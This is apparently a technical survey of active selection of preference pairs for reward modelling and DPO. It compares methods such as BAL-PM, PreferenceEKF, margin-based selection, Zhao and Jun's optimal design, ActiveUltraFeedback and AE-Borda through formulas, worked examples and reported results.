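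Gleave and Irving tested several scores. The simplest picks the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50:50, and another picks the pair on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. None did significantly better than random selection. Gleave and Irving suspect that the 50:50 rule mostly picked noisy pairs, because label noise varies a lot between pairs of summaries and is often large enough to hide reward uncertainty. But the ensemble was supposed to separate label noise from reward uncertainty, and it didn't do significantly better than random selection either.

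To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it in place of the human judges. This gave them the true probability of every choice, so they could compare the ensemble's error on each pair with how much its members disagreed. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's averaged predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration is not evidence that a model can distinguish reward uncertainty from label noise.

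Gleave and Irving attribute this to the members being too similar, since they all started from the same pre-trained model. This would be a serious obstacle, because starting from a pre-trained model also keeps the number of labels manageable. They add that the pool contained only existing pairs of summaries, and that active selection might have worked better with newly written pairs.

### BAL-PM and the problem of near-duplicates

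*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the problem to how such methods choose batches. Labellers work in parallel and retraining is slow, so a developer has to select many pairs before seeing any new labels, and the disagreement scores stay fixed in the meantime. If one pair scores high, similar pairs will too, and the method selects them all, even though labelling the first might have made the others unnecessary.

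This is easy to see in the Reddit data, because its tens of thousands of pairs share only about 14,000 prompts. When Melo and colleagues selected by disagreement alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards variety:

$$\text{score}(x,a,a') = U(x,a,a') + \lambda\Big[\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big].$$

U is the ensemble's disagreement about the pair, and λ sets the weight of the second term. A frozen language model maps each prompt to a point in d-dimensional space. D(x) is twice the distance from the prompt to its k-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is large for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of already selected prompts within a distance of D(x)/2 from the prompt, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The score falls as more nearby prompts are selected.

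In each round, BAL-PM does the following:

1. Train the ensemble on all the labels so far and compute U for every pair in the pool.
2. Select the pair with the highest score.
3. Raise the count n for every prompt close to the selected one.
4. Repeat the previous two steps until the batch is full, then send it to the judges.

The term in square brackets comes from an estimate of the entropy of the selected prompts, which measures how widely they spread over the space. It does not depend on how many different answers the model might give to a prompt, so the kitten prompt gets no advantage from its eight names.

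The ensemble also needs less compute than the one Gleave and Irving used. Its members are small networks that take the frozen model's output as input, so the large model processes each text only once.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the same Reddit comparisons, using a frozen model of 7 billion parameters and labels from people. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same prediction accuracy. It needed 68% fewer on comparisons between summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool. Selection by disagreement alone was again no better than random on the Reddit data, though it helped on the news articles. The reduction on Reddit was about the same, 31% to 33%, when they replaced the frozen model with ones of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

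These savings are for training a preference model, which Melo and colleagues scored by the probability it gave to people's choices in held-out comparisons. They left training a language model on the selected data to future work, so a developer can't assume that a third fewer labels would produce an equally good chatbot. They also warn that the variety term could favour nonsensical prompts if the frozen model scatters them across the space.

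In BAL-PM's ablations, disagreement and variety both contributed. This is some evidence that reward uncertainty is worth estimating for language, but only when combined with something that keeps the method from repeatedly selecting nearly identical questions.

### PreferenceEKF

Ensembles are a crude way to represent reward uncertainty, since five or ten models can't cover all the rewards that fit the labels. Zhou and Biyik's *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) replaces the ensemble with an extended Kalman filter, a standard robotics tool for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. Their method, PreferenceEKF, treats the reward model's weights as the quantity and each preference label as a measurement. It keeps a best estimate of the weights with error bars, and updates both after each new label.

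Storing the error bars for a whole network would take too much memory, because their number grows with the square of the number of weights. PreferenceEKF therefore lets the weights vary in only 200 directions, which it finds by tracking how the weights change during a short training run on 8 labelled pairs. It can then draw 100 reward models from the resulting distribution and select the pair with the highest disagreement score, calculated with the same formula that gives 0.33 nats for prompt B.

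Zhou and Biyik tested this without a language model, on 12 simulated tasks such as walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, with some deliberate noise, and each method could choose 60 of them. PreferenceEKF learned the reward significantly faster than an ensemble of five networks, and its training took about a fifth of the time.

Choosing the labels contributed little to this result. PreferenceEKF scored only 0.01 higher on the area under the learning curve with selected labels than with random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The paper's own significance tests do not support the claim, made in one passage of the appendix, that every method does better with active selection. The ensemble gained clearly from selection, by 0.12. Dropout, the technique that Mehta and colleagues use to measure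 uncertainty, did slightly worse with selected labels than with random ones.

The choice of score also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik selected pairs by the entropy of the predicted preference, which doesn't separate reward uncertainty from label noise, PreferenceEKF no longer outperformed its random version, even on average.

Zhou and Biyik also ran the comparison with labels from crowd workers instead of the program, and none of the five methods they tested beat its own random version. They think this is because the workers wanted different things, while PreferenceEKF assumes a single annotator with one set of preferences. Their main reward models were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models as large as those built on language models.

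## Should labels go to pairs the model finds clear or to pairs it finds close?

Muldrew and colleagues label the pairs the language model ranks most confidently. Many active learning methods instead label the pairs the model can barely separate. The disagreement is partly about what "clear" means, since a pair can be clear to the judge, or to a separate reward model, without being clear to the language model being trained.

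### The weight on a confident mistake

The argument for large margins comes from the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how one labelled pair changes the model. The change is proportional to

$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(a_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(a_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,a_l)-\hat r(x,a_w)\big),$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket is a direction that makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other one. The gradient weight, w, sets how far the model moves in that direction. If the margin is 4 and the judge contradicts the model, w is 0.98. If the judge agrees, w is 0.02. At a margin of zero it is 0.5 whatever the judge decides.

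A pair that the model confidently ranks wrongly gets nearly twice the gradient weight of a tie. Muldrew and colleagues therefore expect the margin rule to help early in fine-tuning, when the implicit rewards are still often wrong. But the rule also selects pairs that the model confidently ranks correctly, and these produce almost no update.

Muldrew and colleagues did not work out how these two effects balance, so the following calculation is not theirs. Let m be the margin and p the probability that the model has ranked the pair wrongly. The expected gradient weight is

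$$p\,\sigma(m) + (1-p)\,\sigma(-m).$$

If the model is calibrated, it is wrong with probability p = σ(−m), and the expression becomes 2σ(m)σ(−m). The table compares this case with two overconfident models, one wrong 30% of the time and the other wrong half the time at every margin above zero.

| Margin | Weight if the model is wrong | Weight if it is right | Expected, calibrated | Expected, wrong 30% of the time | Expected, wrong half the time |
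|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

For a calibrated model, a pair's expected weight falls steadily as its margin grows. A pair with a large margin has a higher expected weight than a tied pair only if the model ranks such pairs wrongly more than half the time, and in that case the developer could improve the ranking by reversing it.

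The gradient weight also ignores direction. Two judges who disagree about a pair push the model in opposite directions. Let q be the probability that a judge prefers response a to a′, and q̂ the model's prediction of q. Averaged over judges, the update is

$$\beta\,(q-\hat q)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(a\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(a'\mid x)\big].$$

If judges split evenly and the model predicts an even split, each label has a gradient weight of 0.5, but the updates average out to zero, so the large weight only amplifies label noise. In general, the average update scales with q − q̂, where q is the share of judges who choose response a and q̂ is the share the model predicts. If q is 88%, this factor is 0.38 when the model predicts 50% and 0.76 when it predicts 12%. The pairs worth labelling are those where the model's prediction is far from the judges' actual split, and the margin can't identify them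 because it reflects only the prediction.

### The rest of the gradient

This calculation does not refute the margin rule, because the gradient weight multiplies the bracketed difference, which varies between pairs. The difference is zero for two identical responses and may be larger for two very different ones. For a calibrated model, it would have to be 2.4 times as long at a margin of 2 as at a margin of zero to make up for the lower weight, and 14 times as long at a margin of 4.

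The bracketed difference probably gets longer as the margin grows. If training has moved the model only slightly, the margin is roughly β times the inner product of that movement and the difference, so doubling the difference doubles the margin. If the difference's length grew in proportion to the margin, a calibrated model's expected gradient would be zero at a margin of zero, largest at about 1.5, and smaller beyond that. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) similarly recommends that reward models be trained on comparisons between responses with moderate reward differences, while also covering a wide range of the model's representation space.

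The models in the 2024 experiment may also have been badly calibrated, since Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the pairs chosen by margin. But a calibrated model would also make some confident mistakes (on 12% of pairs if every margin were 2), so finding them doesn't by itself prove overconfidence.

The randomly selected pairs are more informative because they were spread fairly evenly from confidently wrong to confidently right. If the spread were perfectly even, rankings made with 90% confidence would be wrong half the time. The last column of the table would then apply, so choosing pairs with a large margin would not reduce the expected weight, and the responses in those pairs would probably differ more.

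However, the reset between rounds complicates the argument because it returns every implicit reward to zero and every gradient weight to 0.5. A pair that the previous model ranked wrongly then gets a higher weight only if training on the older labels makes the new model repeat the mistake. The argument applies more directly to the version without a reset, which takes less compute, and the margin rule also did better than random selection there.

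### Weighing both possible labels

Another option is to calculate the update that each possible label would cause, since the developer has to choose pairs before knowing their labels. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) score pairs this way in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*. The Sharpe ratio comes from finance, where it is an investment's average excess return divided by the variability of that return. Applied to gradients, it favours pairs that would produce a substantial update whichever response the judge prefers.

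A simplified version, which is not their formula, shows how this differs from the margin rule. It takes the gradient weight under each label and divides the average by the standard deviation, assuming a calibrated model. At a margin of 2, the average is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.85. At a margin of 0.5 the ratio is about 4, and it grows without limit as the margin approaches zero, where both labels give the same weight. This version therefore strongly favors close pairs. It also doesn't account for how different the two responses are, because the length of the bracketed difference multiplies both the average and the standard deviation and cancels.

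### Zhao and Jun's case for close pairs

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) argues for close pairs on different grounds. Zhao and Jun want to learn which response people prefer in every pair of a fixed pool. They use frozen features and write a pair's true reward difference as z·θ\*, where z holds the pair's d features and θ\* the unknown weights. The method succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward difference has the right sign for every pair. The method assumes that no pair is an exact tie, since a tie has no right sign.

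They prefer this goal to the suboptimality gap because the gap depends only on the top choice. If a prompt has three responses of different quality, a reward model that ranks the best one first has a gap of zero even if it swaps the other two.

To get a sign right, the developer needs an error bar that excludes zero. The remaining uncertainty is how much the error bar would have to shrink to exclude zero, which equals the confidence width minus the absolute value of the estimate. The table shows three invented pairs.

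| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Confidence width (±) | Error bar | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Q | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

Active Preference Optimization (APO), Das and colleagues' method, picks the pair with the widest error bar, so it would choose P, although the sign of P's difference is already settled. A rule that picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference would choose R. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, so it would choose Q, which is close and poorly known.

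The greedy rule is a shortcut. Their main algorithm plans how to divide the whole budget between pairs. If $\lambda_z$ is the share of labels that goes to pair z, the ideal division is

$$\lambda^*=\arg\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\,\frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}}{|z^\top\theta^*|},\qquad H(\lambda)=\sum_z \lambda_z\,\sigma'(z^\top\theta^*)\,zz^\top.$$

The matrix H measures how much information the labels carry, so the numerator is proportional to the error bar on pair z. Dividing by the true reward difference makes the requirement stricter for close pairs. G-optimal design, a standard criterion, minimises the widest error bar without dividing by the reward difference.

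Close pairs also provide more information per label, because the sigmoid is steepest where the rewards are equal. Its slope σ′ is 0.25 for a tie, 0.105 for a reward difference of 2 and 0.018 for a difference of 4. At a reward difference of m, the slope equals σ(m)σ(−m), which is half the expected gradient weight of a calibrated model, so both arguments depend on the same flattening of the sigmoid. As with DPO, the content of the pairs also matters, because labels that all concern one direction in the feature space leave the other directions unknown, however close the pairs are.

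### The guarantee

The ideal division depends on θ\*, which is what the developer is trying to learn. Zhao and Jun's algorithm approximates it in rounds:

1. Buy a warm-up set of labels using G-optimal design, and fit a first estimate of θ\*.
2. Set a target precision, which is 1 in the first round and halves in each later one.
3. Use the current estimate to plan the cheapest set of labels that reaches the target for all unresolved pairs.
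4. Buy those labels, refit, and remove every pair whose estimated reward difference exceeds the target.
5. When no pairs remain, buy fresh labels for all the pairs selected during the rounds, and fit the final reward on those.

The last step is needed because the error-bar formula holds only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels used in the fit. This step roughly doubles the number of labels bought after the warm-up. The algorithm also assumes that asking about the same pair again gives a new, independent answer.

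Zhao and Jun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final reward ranks every pair correctly. They also prove a limit on the number of labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has the form

$$\rho^* + \rho_0 + \kappa d^2,\qquad \rho^*=\min_\lambda\max_z\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

Here κ is the reciprocal of the sigmoid's smallest slope over the pairs in the pool, and ρ₀ resembles ρ\* without the reward difference in the denominator. The guarantee is instance-dependent, so the number of labels depends on how difficult the pool is. If most pairs have large reward differences, ρ\* is small. Earlier bounds for active preference learning, which typically fall like d/√T, are the same for easy and hard pools.

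Suppose, for example, there are 100 pairs, each with its own separate features. In 99 of them the reward difference is 1, and in the other it is 0.1. Each of the 99 contributes about 5 to ρ\*, and the close pair contributes about 400, for a total near 900. A widest-error-bar rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so it has to label every pair about as often as the close pair requires, which takes about 51,000 labels in the same units. Zhao and Jun prove the general version of this comparison for their greedy rule, which stops labelling a pair once its sign is settled. They give no guarantee for the greedy rule outside this simple case of separate features.

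The example also shows the weakness of the goal, which treats all wrong signs alike, however small the reward difference. With a reward difference of 0.1, judges pick the better response 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 labels to distinguish that from an even split by two standard errors. A policy that got this pair wrong would lose only 0.1 in reward, but Zhao and Jun's criterion counts it as a full failure.

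They also prove a lower bound for any method that meets the same standard on every problem. Apart from constants and logarithms, ρ\* exceeds this lower bound by a factor of at most κ/8. This limit is about 7 if the largest reward difference in the pool is 4, and about 370 if it is 8. The near-optimality applies only to ρ\*, not the other two terms.

Those other terms can be very large. The warm-up requires the developer to know a lower bound on the sigmoid's slope, and its stated size grows with κd². For a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features and reward differences up to 1, the formula gives about six million warm-up labels at δ = 0.05, whereas Zhao and Jun used 75 in their experiment on such a pool.

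### Results with frozen features

That experiment used 100 synthetic pairs with known rewards. Sixty were easy, and the other 40 had reward differences between 0.045 and 0.09. The guarantee doesn't cover the algorithm as it was run, because it used the short warm-up, shrank its target more slowly, and reused all its labels. Over 50 runs, it settled the sign of the reward difference for more pairs than any of five baselines, both at about 10,000 labels and at 20,000.

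The rule that always picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference did by far the worst. The hard pairs mostly shared one direction in the feature space, so the labels collected under this rule were mostly about that direction and gave little information about the easy pairs. Choosing close pairs without considering the confidence width can therefore be worse than choosing pairs at random.

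Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on real data, using Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses. They trained only a linear reward on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. With labels added in batches of 50, the greedy rule reached higher accuracy on held-out comparisons than all five baselines. D-optimal design, another criterion based only on error bars, did well early and then stopped improving. The smallest-difference rule improved slowly at first and ended with about the same accuracy as the greedy rule.

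For each of 1,000 prompts, they also used each reward to pick the best of eight responses that another model had written. Two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule beat every baseline at all three label budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero. Zhao and Jun did not train a language model on any of the selected data, and they leave open how much a better reward model would improve one.

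### Large quality gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues trained language models and found an advantage for clear pairs. In their pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback, 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each answer every prompt. The pipeline then picks two of the 30 responses for the judge to compare. Every prompt gets one comparison, so the pipeline selects response pairs but not prompts.

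It predicts quality with an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen reward model. The ensemble's average is the predicted reward, and the spread between its members gives an upper and a lower bound for each response. After each batch of 64 prompts, the ensemble trains on the new labels. The judge is a language model, Qwen 3 235B, which scores responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following.

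Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection rules. Double Reverse Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response between its lower and upper bounds and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB uses no random draws. It picks the two responses with the largest possible gap, measured from the upper bound of one to the lower bound of the other. Both rules build on the Delta Learning Hypothesis of Geng and colleagues (2025), which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good they are.

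They compared these rules with three from research on dueling bandits, a setting where a learner repeatedly compares two options. Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws random rewards and favours the responses with the highest draws. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case comparison and pairs it with its strongest competitor. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. Two other baselines do not use the ensemble. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and assumes, without using the judge, that the larger model's response is better.

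The table gives results on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 prompts. The DPO column shows how many percentage points an 8-billion-parameter model gained on average across four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The reward column shows how many percentage points a reward model trained on the same pairs gained on RewardBench 2.

| Rule | Average quality gap (1–5 scale) | Gain after DPO | Reward model gain |
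|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.62 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

All three dueling bandit rules did worse than random selection after DPO. Each has theoretical guarantees, but for a different task, such as finding the best response. DTS and MaxMinLCB find strong responses, then use the label to compare two of them. InfoMax mostly picks small, older models, whose erratic quality makes them hard to predict.

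Selecting pairs with DRTS or DeltaUCB improved models more than twice as much as selecting them at random. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random pairs. About half the gain came from the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the gain was about 8 points for DRTS and about 4 for random selection. Both rules also kept a clear lead after DPO on three other prompt sets, the largest with 272,000 prompts.

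Melikidze and colleagues explain the result by noise, since a clear difference in quality is a cleaner signal than a choice between two strong answers. Even if a language model judge gives the same answer each time it sees a pair, its arbitrary choices between near-equal responses can still push the policy in inconsistent directions across prompts. When DPO starts, the policy's implicit rewards are all zero, so it predicts an even split for every pair, including those the ensemble finds obvious. In the formula for the average update, q − q̂ is then 0.48 if judges would choose one response 98% of the time, but only 0.05 if they would choose it 55% of the time. The best pairs for DPO are therefore those where the judge has a clear preference that the policy doesn't yet predict.

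This only indirectly supports the margin rule of Muldrew and colleagues, which uses the policy's own ranking and has the policy write both responses. A single model's responses to the same prompt will usually be closer in quality than those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model and a 671-billion-parameter one. ActiveUltraFeedback needs some bad responses to create its gaps. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, the gain for DRTS fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was 9.0.

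### Learning a reward and moving a policy

DeltaQwen had the best result after DPO without using any labels, but its data produced a much worse reward model than random pairs did. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weak reward model to a lack of variety, since every comparison involves the same two models. Random selection is weak for DPO but does well for reward models, which they take as a sign that variety matters more for reward models than a large quality gap does.

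DRTS and DeltaUCB, the rules Melikidze and colleagues propose, have no reliable advantage over random selection for reward models either. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, DRTS averaged a reward model gain of 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 for random selection in the table. The gains after DPO held up better, at 11.4 and 10.1. The higher figures in the table may partly reflect tuning, because they chose the ensemble's settings by performance on these benchmarks, and random selection has no such settings.

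The benefit for policies also depends on the training method. With IPO, an alternative to DPO, random selection gained 12.3 points, DeltaUCB 12.6 and DRTS 15.8. With SimPO, another alternative, random selection gained 16.6, DeltaUCB 17.5 and DRTS 18.1. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1 points for IPO and 1.5 for SimPO, so most of these leads are too small to be convincing from single runs. Random selection needed far more pairs to achieve its gains, though.

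The rules of Zhao and Jun therefore suit a developer who wants an accurate reward, especially one that has to separate responses of similar quality. Such a reward is most likely to be wrong on close pairs, provided the method also accounts for the confidence width. DRTS and DeltaUCB suit a developer who wants to improve a policy with DPO and can draw on responses of very uneven quality. The margin rule and the Sharpe-ratio method also aim to improve the policy, but they score a pair by its effect on DPO training instead of its predicted quality gap. The margin rule's advantage depends on overconfidence, so it should shrink as the policy's rankings become better calibrated.

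## What did the first method with a proof assume, and why is that restrictive?

The workshop paper *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) proved that the suboptimality gap of its method, AE-Borda, shrinks as labels accumulate. A longer paper, *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), gave the same theorem and added a version of the method for language models. The proof assumes that the hidden reward and its Borda score both belong to the same limited class of functions. This is restrictive because a reward can belong to such a class while its Borda score does not.

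### From pairs to single responses

Standard regression predicts a number for one input, but a preference label concerns two responses. AE-Borda gets around this by always drawing the second response at random. The Borda score of a response is the probability that it beats such an opponent:

$$g(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim U}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(x,a) - r^*(x,a')\big)\big],$$

where U gives every possible response the same probability. If a label counts as 1 when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, the average label for response a is exactly g(x, a). Each label is therefore a noisy measurement of one response's Borda score. The response with the highest Borda score also has the highest reward, because the sigmoid always increases.

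AE-Borda estimates the score with kernel ridge regression. A kernel k is a formula for how similar two prompt-response pairs are, and the regression predicts a new pair's score from the labels on similar pairs. It also gives an error bar:

$$\mu_t = \mathbf{k}_t^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{w}_t, \qquad s_t^2 = k_0 - \mathbf{k}_t^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t.$$

Here **w** holds the labels so far, **k** holds the similarities between the new pair and the labelled ones, and K holds the similarities among the labelled ones. k₀ is the new pair's similarity to itself, and λ controls the smoothing. The formula for the error bar s does not include the labels, so s shrinks when the judge labels a similar pair, whatever the judge decides. The optimistic score is μ + βs and the pessimistic score is μ − βs, where β comes from the theorem.

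Each round of AE-Borda has four steps:

1. For every prompt, find the highest optimistic score and the highest pessimistic score among its responses. Select the prompt where these two numbers differ most.
2. Take the response with the highest optimistic score as the first response.
3. Draw the second response uniformly at random.
4. Get the label and refit the regression.

The final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest pessimistic score from any round. The table shows two invented prompts with two responses each.

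| Prompt | Response | Predicted Borda score | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| P | 2 | 0.30 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| Q | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Q | 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.65 |

For P, the highest optimistic score is 0.80 and the highest pessimistic score is 0.70, a difference of 0.10. For Q, the difference is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25, so AE-Borda selects Q and has the judge compare Q's second response with a random opponent. P's second response has the widest error bar in the table, but it cannot be the best response for P, so measuring it more precisely would not improve the policy.

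### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap after T labels satisfies

$$R(T) \le O\!\left(\frac{L_1}{\sqrt{T}}\Big(B + \Phi_T\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\Big)\right).$$

The constants B and L₁ come from the assumptions. Φ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that T noisy measurements could reveal about the reward if taken at the best places. It is small when the kernel treats many pairs as similar, because a few measurements are then enough to estimate the reward for the rest.

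For a linear kernel with d features, Φ_T grows like d log T, so the bound falls almost as fast as 1/√T. For the squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, Mehta and colleagues use the growth rate (log T)^(d+1), where d is the number of input dimensions. This expression divided by √T increases until the natural logarithm of T reaches 2(d + 1), and then falls. The turning point is at about 400 labels with two dimensions and about 3.6 billion with ten.

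The proof goes as follows:

1. With high probability, every error bar contains the true Borda score in every round. This step needs a limit on the Borda score's norm, and it needs the random second response, which makes each label an unbiased measurement.
2. A small shortfall in Borda score means a small shortfall in reward, up to the factor L₁.
3. At any prompt, the final policy's shortfall in Borda score is at most the difference between the highest optimistic and highest pessimistic scores in any round. AE-Borda always selects the prompt where this difference is largest, so the error bar on the selected response limits the shortfall at every other prompt too.
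4. The error bars on the selected responses cannot all stay wide, because the sum of their squares is at most a multiple of Φ_T. Averaging over T rounds produces the 1/√T.

The third step lets the theorem cover the worst prompt in the pool, even if no judge has ever seen it.

### The two assumptions

A kernel determines a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains the functions one can build from the kernel's similarities. Each function in the space has a norm, which roughly measures how sharply it varies. Assumption 4.1 is that both functions have a norm of at most B, and that the developer knows B:

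$$\|r^*\|_k \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \|g\|_k \le B.$$

Mehta and colleagues say that this assumption is stronger than the standard one, which limits only the reward's norm. They call it "not ideal" in the workshop version, but include it because they could not easily derive a limit on the Borda score's norm from a limit on the reward's. Knowing B also matters in practice, because the error bars use β = 2B + √(2Φ + 1 + log(2/δ)). If the developer sets B too low, the error bars may be too narrow and the first step of the proof fails.

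Assumption 4.2 is that some constant L₁ exists such that, for every prompt x and response a,

$$\frac{1}{L_1}\Big[\max_{a'} r^*(x,a') - r^*(x,a)\Big] \;\le\; \max_{a'} g(x,a') - g(x,a).$$

The second assumption rules out responses that have a much lower reward than the best one but almost the same Borda score. Mehta and colleagues justify it by the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, but that constant is an upper bound on the slope, and the assumption requires a lower bound. The sigmoid's slope has a positive lower bound only if the rewards are bounded, which Assumption 4.1 ensures for the usual kernels. L₁ is then at most κ, the reciprocal of the smallest slope. So the second assumption adds little restriction to the first, although L₁ may be large.

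### Three responses that break the linear case

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 0, 1 and 4, and the only feature is the reward itself. With a linear kernel, the function space contains only multiples of that feature, so it includes the exact reward, with a weight of 1.

The response with reward 0 has a probability of 0.5 of beating a copy of itself, 0.269 of beating the response with reward 1, and 0.018 of beating the response with reward 4. Its Borda score is the average of these three probabilities.

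| Reward | Borda score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.262 |
| 1 | 0.426 |
| 4 | 0.812 |

The feature is zero when the reward is zero, so no weight can produce the first score. Adding a constant feature would fix that, but the three points would still not lie on a line, because the score rises by 0.164 over the first unit of reward and by only 0.128 per unit after that. Assumption 4.1 is therefore false here for every value of B, even though the reward is as simple as it could be.

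Das and colleagues make this objection in general form. They say the assumption requires the reward and the Borda score to be linear in the same features, but the sigmoid makes the score non-linear. They allow one trivial exception, where every prompt-response pair has its own feature. With 1,000 prompts and 10 responses each, that would require 10,000 weights, and a label on one pair would give no information about any other. The bound grows with the number of weights, so it would be of little use.

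### General kernels and the numerical check

The objection applies only to the linear special case, while Mehta and colleagues prove their theorem for general kernels. With a squared exponential kernel and a finite pool of distinct inputs, the space contains every function on the pool, including the three Borda scores above, so the remaining question is how large B has to be.

Mehta and colleagues examined this numerically by drawing 1,000 random smooth reward functions for each of six combinations of prompt and response dimensions, estimating each function's Borda score, and comparing the two norms.

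| Prompt dimensions | Response dimensions | Share of functions where the Borda norm was smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 89% |
| 1 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

They conclude that the Borda norm is almost always smaller than the reward's norm, and when it is, a limit on the reward's norm would cover both. The exception is the case with no prompt and a one-dimensional response, where the Borda norm was usually larger.

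This is reassuring about smooth random functions but not about human preferences, since none of the rewards came from people or from a language model's features. The check also estimates each norm from a smoothed fit to 1,000 points. Such a fit gives a finite norm for any function, even one outside the space, so the check can compare norms but cannot show that the Borda score belongs to the space.

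*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reviews several kernel methods that avoid this problem by placing only the reward in the function space. One of these, from *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (2025), fits the difference in rewards directly to the preference labels and needs no Borda score. However, its prediction has no exact formula, and κ multiplies λ in the error bar. These methods compare options without prompts, and their theorems limit the total reward lost during learning, so they do not replace AE-Borda's guarantee for the worst prompt. They do suggest that the assumption about the Borda score comes from AE-Borda's shortcut and that not every kernel method needs it.

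### The cost of a random opponent

Das and colleagues also object that choosing the second response at random wastes labels, because a sensible answer nearly always beats a random one. Mehta and colleagues had already conceded this in the workshop paper. They call the Borda function "a blunt tool" and the prospect for language models "especially grim", because uniformly random text is likely to be gibberish.

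In an invented example, one prompt has a pool of 100 responses. Two are good, with rewards of 4 and 3, and the other 98 are nonsense with a reward of 0. The good responses have Borda scores of 0.975 and 0.941, and separating these scores by two standard errors takes about 285 labels per response, or 570 in total. If the judge could compare the two good responses directly, the better one would win 73% of the time, and about 15 labels would be enough to tell that from an even split.

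Nonsense opponents also make the bound worse. In this pool, a difference of 1 in reward becomes a difference of only 0.033 in Borda score, so L₁ has to be about 30, compared with about 8 in the three-response example. The largest reward difference is 4 in both cases, so κ is 57 in both.

Das and colleagues object that the earlier bound grows in proportion to κ, while theirs grows with √κ. The theorem for AE-Borda contains L₁ instead of κ. L₁ can be much smaller, but it gets closer to κ when most opponents are terrible, as random text would be. The difference between κ and √κ can then be large. Ben Yahmed and colleagues calculate that κ exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5, and its square root is about 150. But both results are upper bounds, so the smaller one doesn't prove that its method needs fewer labels.

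Das and colleagues are mistaken in one of their criticisms, that AE-Borda is held to a weaker standard because it competes with the response that has the best Borda score rather than the one that beats every alternative. Under the Bradley-Terry model these are the same response, and Mehta and colleagues define their gap by the reward, just as Das and colleagues do.

### AE-Borda-DPO

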